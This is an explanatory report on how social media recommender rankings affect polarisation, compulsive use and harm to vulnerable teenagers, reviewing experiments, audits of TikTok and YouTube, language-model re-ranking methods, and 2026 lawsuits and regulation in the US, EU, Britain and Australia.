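The rankings also made people's experiences on the platforms slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index that covers both bad experiences and good ones, such as learning something useful or feeling a meaningful connection. The paper's summary describes this as an increase in reports of negative experiences, but the index could also have fallen because people had fewer good ones. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the fall. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the team did too little testing with users, or that more news about the other side is "just kind of a downer".

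Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Participants used these sites in their browsers for only a few minutes a day, so the changes were roughly 7% less time on Facebook, 11% less on Reddit and 11% more on X. The increase on X may be overstated, because the paper presents these figures as effects of all five rankings, but they match its figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankings combined, to the nearest hundredth of a minute. A simple average of the five effects on X gives an increase of only about 0.13 minutes a day.

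Even so, two of the five rankings significantly increased time on X, and one significantly reduced it. A company can't assume that its current ranking already holds people's attention as well as possible, or that every improvement for society would drive users away.

The extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, partly because creators would adapt their posts to it. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to write posts that the software rates as compassionate even when they aren't. Some of the team are building similar feeds for Bluesky, where people could choose to use them.

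### Moving hostile posts down

An earlier experiment on X made a narrower change and found a larger effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) re-ranked the feeds of American users before the 2024 election. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of the average feed.

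The 1,256 participants used their normal feeds for three days. For the next seven days, some had hostile posts moved far down, others had extra hostile posts added, and the rest kept their normal feeds.

| Compared with unchanged feeds | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards (0 to 100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
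| Anger while scrolling (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while scrolling (0 to 100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Raising and lowering exposure to the posts moved feelings in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the posts themselves caused the change. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The changes in anger and sadness didn't show up in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably brief. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts.

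Stray's team compares its 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 here, but Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards opponents, while the 1.5 is a change in the gap between the two sides, some of which came from people cooling towards their own party. The difference between the experiments is therefore larger than it looks. One likely reason is that Piccardi's experiment changed people's feeds more. Its participants had agreed to use X daily in a browser, all had some politics in their feeds, and the software removed nearly all the hostile posts from view. The experiment also lasted only ten days, so some of the effect may have been temporary.

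Both experiments provide weak evidence that demoting hostile posts does more than promoting civil ones. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, moving constructive posts up had a significant effect only when the software also moved toxic ones down. But the difference between those two rankings was not significant, and Add News worked about as well without demoting anything.

### Limits on repeated themes

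Unlike a hostile post, which can make someone angry on its own, a single fitness video rarely does any damage. A platform can leave such videos up and limit how many each person sees. If harm grows with the square of the number seen, halving that number removes three-quarters of the harm.

TikTok (2021) announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending runs of similar videos about extreme dieting or fitness, sadness or breakups. It already avoided showing two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. In November 2023, YouTube announced that, for teenagers, it would limit repeated recommendations of videos that idealise certain bodies, weights or fitness levels, or that show intimidation or fights without contact. It later extended these limits to teenagers worldwide, then added videos that promote get-rich-quick schemes, portray cheating or harmful pranks, or encourage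 teenagers to ridicule others. According to YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and tweens*, teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they repeatedly see idealised standards.

How well a limit works depends on how the company defines repetition. A rule against showing two sad videos in a row would allow a feed that alternates between sad videos and cat videos, even though half of it is sad. A cap on a theme's share of the feed over a day or a week would catch this. YouTube's guide doesn't give a figure for how much repetition is too much.

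No outside researcher seems to have tested YouTube's limits. Because the limits apply only to young users, researchers could start by running pairs of accounts that behave identically but give different ages, then comparing how many body-image videos each receives. Other protections for teenagers could explain part of any difference.

The nearest evidence for TikTok comes from audits with other aims, and it isn't encouraging. Nearly four years after the 2021 announcement, Amnesty International's French test accounts still ended up seeing almost only sad videos. TikTok's limits either didn't cover those videos or didn't change the feed enough. In the audit *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, an account that watched fitness videos got about 25 times as many of them as an account that skipped everything. This is weaker evidence about the limits, because the researchers counted all fitness videos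 and TikTok had mentioned only extreme ones.

Limits also depend on software that detects the theme, and Meta's existing tools rarely did so in its study of teenagers. If the software can't distinguish recovery videos from harmful ones, a strict cap could also reduce the support people get.

### Giving users more control

A platform can instead let each user decide what is too much. TikTok offers a "Not Interested" option, keyword filters and a button that refreshes the feed. The same audit tested "Not Interested" by giving several accounts identical viewing histories, so any later difference between their feeds had to come from what the accounts did next or from chance.

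In a first test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos shown to accounts that kept watching them. Skipping them lowered the share to 16%, and marking each one "Not Interested" lowered it to 4.75%, about as low as for an account with no history. The researchers then ran five trials each for cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten of the 15 trials, and the two worked about equally well in the other five.

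Many users say the option doesn't work, but their reports and the test results can both be right. Users have to open the share menu or hold a finger on the video to find the option, and the test accounts pressed it on every matching video for 200 videos, which takes unusual patience. Someone who wanted to see no more diet videos might also say the option doesn't work if one in twenty videos were still about dieting.

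The gains could also be temporary. After 200 videos, some accounts stopped objecting and went back to watching the topic.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 trials | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

A "relapse" here means that the account got significantly more videos on the topic than an identical account that kept objecting. For cooking, a good recommender should do this, since people change their minds. But if a person with an eating disorder rejects diet videos on a good day and watches them on a bad one, the feed would be responding to the illness. A block that took a day to lift, like the app limits in the Phone Dashboard experiment, would make the person's earlier decision last longer, but none of these studies tested one.

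Resetting a feed has a similar weakness. The audit's new accounts had heavily personalised feeds within 200 videos, so someone who resets their feed but still lingers on the same videos could have much the same feed again within an evening or two.

Turning off personalisation is harder to undo by accident, and it reduced problematic use in the European experiment with TikTok users. But users also lose the comforting videos that personalisation would have found, and those who had been seeing few hateful posts can end up seeing more, as Kalra found in India.

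### Filtering with language models

Most of these remedies need software that can judge what a post is about and how it might affect someone. Platforms have long used classifiers, which are programs trained on large sets of labelled examples. Classifiers tend to miss new kinds of harm, such as the latest dangerous challenge. Language models can follow written instructions instead of relying on labelled examples.

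*Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* describes software that shows a language model two posts at a time and asks which is harmful. A post gets a point each time the model picks it, and neither gets one if both seem harmless. The posts with the most points go to the bottom of the feed. In simulated feeds of 20 items, this put more harmless items near the top than two commercial classifiers did, even when the model had no definition or examples of harm. The starting figures in the paper don't match its stated mix of harmful and harmless videos, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

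Comparing every pair in both orders takes 380 comparisons for one feed of 20 posts, which would be expensive for a large platform. The comparisons also leave out who is watching and what they have already seen. The method could catch a choking challenge, but would probably miss a smoothie video that is harmful only as part of a long series.

#### Taking the user's state into account

RankAid, a method for people at risk of suicide, does consider who is watching. Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *First, do no harm*, adjust the score that an ordinary recommender gives each item:

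New score = relevance − α × v × ρ + β × v × τ

Here v is the user's vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis), ρ (rho) is the item's risk, and τ (tau) is its power to comfort. The platform chooses α and β, which set the strength of the penalty and the bonus. Negative scores become zero. When v is 0, the recommendations don't change.

In the paper's data, the thriller *Copycat* has a risk of 0.7 and a comfort value of 0.3, while *Toy Story* has a risk of 0.05 and a comfort value of 0.85. Suppose a recommender gives *Copycat* a relevance of 0.9 for some user and *Toy Story* 0.7, and that α and β are both 0.2, as in the main test. In an extreme crisis, *Copycat*'s score drops to 0.82 and *Toy Story*'s rises to 0.86. *Toy Story* ranks higher once the user's vulnerability passes about 0.83.

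Díaz-Álvarez and colleagues tested the formula on a public set of film ratings. A language model, told to act as a clinical psychologist, rated each film from its title, genres and synopsis. As simulated vulnerability rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful films in the top ten fell from 9.2% to zero, and the share of comforting ones rose from 53% to 97%. A standard measure of how well the ranking matched users' real ratings, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.220 to 0.150. This is a loss of almost a third, though the researchers call it slight.

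The test involved no patients. It used the same labels to rank the films and to count the harmful ones, so the fall to zero shows that the formula works as designed, but not whether anyone would feel better. The method also assumes that the platform already knows how vulnerable each user is. To find out, a company would have to monitor people for signs of suicidal thoughts, which many would find intrusive. Its mistakes could also keep people from films they want, for example by showing cartoons to a grieving person who wants a sad film.

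#### When better matching makes things worse

Language models can also make a feed more harmful if the company uses them only to match people's tastes. In *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used the YouTube histories of 97 Americans. They gave three language models summaries of ten videos a person had watched and asked them to reorder the 30 videos YouTube recommended next. The main results cover right-leaning histories.

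The researchers measured the chance that a video of a given kind would rank above a randomly chosen video of another kind, so 0.5 means no preference. When told only to match the viewer's history, the models raised this chance for videos aligned with the viewer's politics from 0.50, in YouTube's own order, to between 0.59 and 0.71. Two of the three models also raised it for conspiratorial or extreme videos, from 0.48 to 0.61 and 0.62. With the third, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it stayed at about 0.50.

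Ghasemian and colleagues then added instructions to show a wider range of topics and viewpoints and to demote conspiratorial or extreme videos. The chance for those videos fell to between 0.24 and 0.43. Most of the gain in relevance also disappeared, but the new order still matched people's interests at least as well as YouTube's.

The same software therefore promoted or demoted extreme videos depending on a few sentences of instructions, so whoever writes those sentences has a lot of power. The software that labelled videos as conspiratorial or extreme was wrong about four in ten of the videos it flagged, so a platform that relied on it would demote many legitimate ones. The study reordered past recommendations, so it can't show what people would have watched.

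### Which change suits which content?

Moving the worst posts down the feed is the best-supported way to reduce political hostility. In the experiments, it reduced engagement only slightly, and Piccardi's team found no sign that it affected one party more than the other. The main objection concerns autonomy, because a company would decide which political views count as antidemocratic. Letting users choose to turn the filter on would answer much of that objection, but the people with the most hostile feeds might be the least likely to use it.

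Bridging is poorly suited to false health claims, since people on both sides can like a fake cure. It makes more sense to demote known falsehoods, as YouTube did in 2019 with miracle cures and the flat-earth theory. However, a filter that checks facts item by item will miss a vaccine story that is true but misleading. Adding reliable news might give readers some context, though in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge it didn't improve their knowledge of the news.

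Platforms should remove content that can kill after one viewing, such as a choking dare or instructions for suicide, because a limit on repetition would come too late. For sad videos and ordinary diet videos, a cap on how often they appear is better than removal, which would take away accounts of illness and recovery that help some viewers. However, nobody has shown that the existing caps work. Ideally, the cap would count recovery videos separately, which requires software that can distinguish videos that encourage recovery from those that promote illness.

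None of these filters helps someone who can't stop watching harmless videos. YouTube now shows under-18s a full-screen reminder to take a break, every 60 minutes by default, but in Meinhardt's experiment people soon learned to dismiss a simple pop-up. The limits people set for themselves in the Phone Dashboard experiment had a more lasting effect. A platform that offered such limits would lose some of the viewing time it sells to advertisers, and would lose more if the limits worked better.

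## What have courts and regulators decided?

In August 2026 Meta agreed to put enforced time limits on teenagers' accounts, only after American states took it to trial. Such lawsuits treat a feed as a badly designed product. European and British law requires platforms to assess and reduce the risks their feeds create, while New York, California and Australia restrict what platforms may offer to minors. These approaches differ most in whether they can address lawful content that harms people only when they see a lot of it.

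### Suing over defective design

The woman who won the Los Angeles case in March 2026, identified in court papers as KGM, was 20. She said she became addicted to social media as a child and that this worsened her mental health. Her lawyers argued that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay existed to keep her using the apps.

The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. It awarded KGM $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million to punish the companies. Meta's share of the combined $6 million was 70% ($4.2 million) and YouTube's was 30% ($1.8 million). TikTok and Snap, which owns Snapchat, had settled with KGM before the trial.

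Meta's spokesperson responded that teenagers' mental health is complex and can't be linked to a single app. That could be true of teenagers in general even if the jury was right about KGM. In a Californian negligence case, the jury has to decide whether the defendant's conduct was more likely than not a "substantial factor" in one person's harm, meaning more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the main cause. The coroner in Molly Russell's case used a similar standard when he found that online material had contributed to her death. The KGM verdict is compatible with small average effects across all users, and it can't show how many other people the platforms have harmed. It also concerned a whole set of features, so it doesn't show how much of the harm came from the recommender.

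The $6 million award is very little to either company, but the trial was the first of more than 20 "bellwethers", test cases that help both sides judge what thousands of similar claims are worth. A thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion. On 9 June a California judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July.

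People often mention this verdict together with one against Meta in New Mexico a day earlier, on 24 March, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The New Mexico case was quite different. The state itself sued, and its 2023 complaint focused on the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram and on Meta's public statements about safety. A recommender can add to the danger of exploitation by suggesting children's accounts to adults, but this is a separate problem from filling a child's feed with one theme.

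#### The states' trial against Meta

A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026 and ended in a settlement eight days later. It arose from lawsuits that 29 state attorneys general had filed against Meta in 2023. According to Fortune (2026), the states alleged that Meta had used infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, likes and appearance-altering filters to exploit adolescents' vulnerabilities. They also accused the company of hiding internal research that linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and body-image problems, and of collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent.

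Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle the claims of 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Because the case settled, no jury decided whether the allegations were true. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the agreement on 26 August, which gave it the force of a court order. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) says Meta has six months to make the product changes, so they are due in late February 2027.

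The main limits apply to everyone under 18 unless a parent lifts them. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives two versions.

| Default limit on Facebook and Instagram | Under the settlement | If other platforms accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily use | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

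The second version addresses a weakness of the first, that a teenager locked out of Instagram can open TikTok. It may also suit Meta. Fortune describes the deal as partly an attempt to constrain TikTok and YouTube, and likens its cost to a 1% tax.

Meta must also silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from under-18s, ban filters that imitate cosmetic procedures, and respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will check that it complies.

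These terms restrict how long teenagers use the apps much more than what the apps recommend. A teenager who went from four hours a day to two would see about half as many of the "eating disorder adjacent" posts counted in Meta's own study, which could help a lot if the harm depends on how many they see. But the posts could still make up the same share of the feed, and a teenager who already spends less than two hours a day on the apps would see no fewer of them.

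Only two terms directly concern the mix of content. Meta promised to maintain, review and improve its existing protections for teenagers, and it must offer them a feed without personalisation. Vihaan, who joined Instagram at 12, told Stocktonia that its algorithm had fed him "fearmongering" content about his acne, and he wants the non-personalised feed to be the default. Evidence from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, gives his view some support. The regulator notes that people given a chronological feed often go back to the engagement-based one, even when they complain about it, and cites a British survey in which only 26% of users had ever used content controls.

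Rubinowitz, a critic, told Techopedia that the settlement leaves infinite scroll, autoplay and the algorithms in place, though the states had called them harmful. He is largely right, but he also listed beauty filters, some of which the settlement bans. A limit that only a parent can lift is much harder to ignore than a pop-up reminder. But unlike the adults in the Phone Dashboard experiment, these teenagers didn't choose their limits, so they have more reason to evade them, for example by giving a false age. The limits' effect therefore depends heavily on how well Meta's age checks work.

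### The objection that design is speech

If every post on Instagram were a blank square, presumably nobody would stay up until three in the morning looking at it, even with endless scrolling and autoplay. Critics of these lawsuits conclude that the posts are what keep people watching, and that suing a company over the "design" of its feed is really suing it over which posts it chose to show.

American law protects platforms' choices about what to show in two ways. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, courts can't treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provided. Someone defamed in a Facebook post therefore generally can't sue Facebook, though they could sue a newspaper that printed the same statement in a letter. The second protection is the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024),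 the Supreme Court said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own content standards. The majority left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to how users behave.

The plaintiffs answer that a company has to make its product reasonably safe, whatever content it carries. They can point to *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead because Snap could have made the filter safer without changing anything its users posted. The same reasoning works well for notifications at 3 a.m. or missing parental controls, but it is harder to apply to a recommender because its function is to choose between posts.

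Judges have disagreed about which claims can proceed. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers assessed the federal complaints feature by feature. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, poor age checks and appearance filters, but held that Section 230 blocked claims about endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement. The judge in charge of the Los Angeles cases was more receptive that year. She let negligence claims proceed, reasoning that the alleged harm came from how the platforms worked, regardless of what users watched. That ruling helped KGM's case reach a jury.

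A federal appeals court in Philadelphia took a third approach in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). A mother sued TikTok because it had recommended a video of the blackout challenge to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting it. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. This reasoning helps plaintiffs get past Section 230, but it also strengthens a platform's claim to First Amendment protection, which covers a company's own speech.

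Platforms argue that the feed is other people's speech under Section 230 and their own speech under the First Amendment. Plaintiffs call this inconsistent, but the two positions are easier to reconcile than that suggests. A newspaper editor uses their own judgement in choosing which readers' letters to print, but the letters are still the readers' words.

The plaintiffs' answer is strongest on compulsive use, since autoplay and the lack of a stopping point can prolong a session of almost any kind of video. It is much weaker on content that harms by accumulation. Eighty-two diet videos hurt a vulnerable viewer because of what is in them, since the same number of guitar videos would not do that harm. Anyone who sues over the diet videos will find it hard to avoid talking about their content, which both protections cover. So the harms most closely tied to a narrowing feed are probably the hardest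 to bring before an American jury.

### Duties to assess and reduce risk

European regulators don't have to separate design from content in this way. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess whether their services, including their recommenders, create serious risks to people's physical and mental wellbeing, and to take reasonable measures against those risks. These duties apply even when the content creating the risk is lawful.

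The European Commission, which enforces the act against these platforms, issued three sets of findings against TikTok in 2026, including one on addictive design on 6 February. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, reports the Commission's view that infinite scroll keeps "rewarding" users with new content and can push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called this account "categorically false and entirely meritless". The maximum fine is 6% of global turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the limit at about $11 billion.

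The July findings were about privacy. The Commission objected to settings that let strangers see children's accounts, according to *EU finds TikTok violates its digital rule book* (McNeil, 2026). The article also reports the Commission's estimate that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok.

In November the European Commission turned to the recommender itself. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when that content is about sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission is especially concerned about minors and vulnerable adults. Of the official actions so far, this comes closest to the idea that items can be "individually okay" but "jointly harmful". It also covers adults, whom most of the other rules leave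 out.

All three sets of findings were still preliminary in November 2026, which news reports sometimes fail to make clear. For example, the headline of Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) sounds like an order. TikTok can still contest the evidence before the Commission decides whether it broke the law, and could then challenge a decision against it in the EU's courts.

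Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, writes that the November findings closely echo Amnesty International's two studies of TikTok, and calls for clear, binding rules on design. Audits like Amnesty's are more useful as evidence in the Commission's case than they would be in the Los Angeles case, where KGM had to prove that the platforms had harmed her in particular. The Commission has to show that TikTok failed to assess and reduce a risk, and evidence of what the feed serves is directly relevant to that.

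#### Britain's list of harmful content

Britain's Online Safety Act focuses more on particular kinds of content. Under the children's codes that the regulator Ofcom published in April 2025, platforms whose recommenders pose a significant risk should keep content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds. These platforms should give less prominence to other harmful material, including content that promotes depression and despair or that shames people for their bodies. A platform may use other methods if they protect children equally well. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

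The codes therefore reach some lawful content that harms by accumulation, and Ofcom's assessment of the risks to children explicitly covers cumulative harm. But the ranking measures apply only to particular categories of content. They cover a video that presents hopelessness as the only honest response to life, but not a recipe for a healthy smoothie, even if it is the fortieth that a girl with anorexia has seen that evening. The EU's broader duty could cover the smoothie recipes. Under the British codes, however, platforms have a much clearer idea of what they have to do, and there is less danger that a regulator will end up judging every theme a teenager might like.

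#### Australia's planned duty of care

In a May 2026 position paper, Australia's eSafety Commissioner recognised cumulative harm, which builds up through repeated exposure to content. The paper does not change the law, and Australia's existing rules do less than it recommends.

Under the Australian government's Basic Online Safety Expectations, platforms should take reasonable steps to make their recommenders safe, for example by letting users opt out or by ranking for diversity. The regulator can force a platform to report on those steps, but it can't fine one just for not meeting the expectations. Separate industry codes are enforceable. They cover specified types of material, such as child abuse, terrorism and pornography, and require tools that help users limit some of it.

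In April 2026 the government committed to legislating a digital duty of care that would require platforms to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm. This duty could cover lawful content that causes harm as it accumulates, because a company that has read the research could foresee that harm. That will depend on how parliament defines harm and how much evidence the regulator needs.

### Restrictions for minors

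New York and California have passed laws that restrict minors' access to "addictive feeds", regardless of what the feeds show. The term broadly covers feeds that choose or order users' posts based on information about the viewer or their device. Platforms may still show minors search results and posts from accounts they follow.

| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Law | SAFE for Kids Act, signed in June 2024 | Senate Bill 976, signed in September 2024 |
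| Personalised feed for under-18s | Only with a parent's consent | Only with a parent's consent |
| Notifications blocked without consent | Midnight to 6 a.m. | Midnight to 6 a.m., and school hours |
| When the feed rule applies | 180 days after the attorney general completes the detailed rules, first proposed in September 2025 | Written to apply from January 2025 to users the platform knows are minors, with age checks from January 2027 |

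These laws cover sad videos and diet videos as much as any others, although their name suggests that they are about compulsive use. They directly address vulnerability matching, because a feed without personalisation can't target teenagers with the themes they linger on. They would do less for a girl who already follows fifty fitness accounts. The recommender may have introduced her to many of those accounts, as X's recommender introduced users to political activists.

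The speech objection applies to these laws too. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law, and in September 2025 a federal appeals court largely refused to block it. The court said that whether a personalised feed counts as expression depends on how its algorithm works, so NetChoice could not defeat the rule for every platform at once. Individual companies can still argue that their own feeds are speech. The court did block a separate requirement to hide like counts by default.

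This may explain why American lawmakers restrict personalisation rather than particular themes. A law requiring platforms to show fewer sad videos would regulate speech by its content, which American courts rarely allow. A feed that gives users more of what they linger on also has the weakest claim to count as expression, so a platform that demotes self-harm content on principle could have a better free-speech defence than one that ranks by clicks.

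Australia has gone further than either state with its rule against accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025. In March 2026 the government tied the definition of a restricted platform more closely to features such as recommenders and endless feeds, saying it wanted the law to focus on what drives addictive behaviour. The rule removes the account that stores a child's history, and with it most of the personalisation, whatever the theme of the content. But it doesn't stop children from watching videos without logging in, and it doesn't change the feed they can join at 16.
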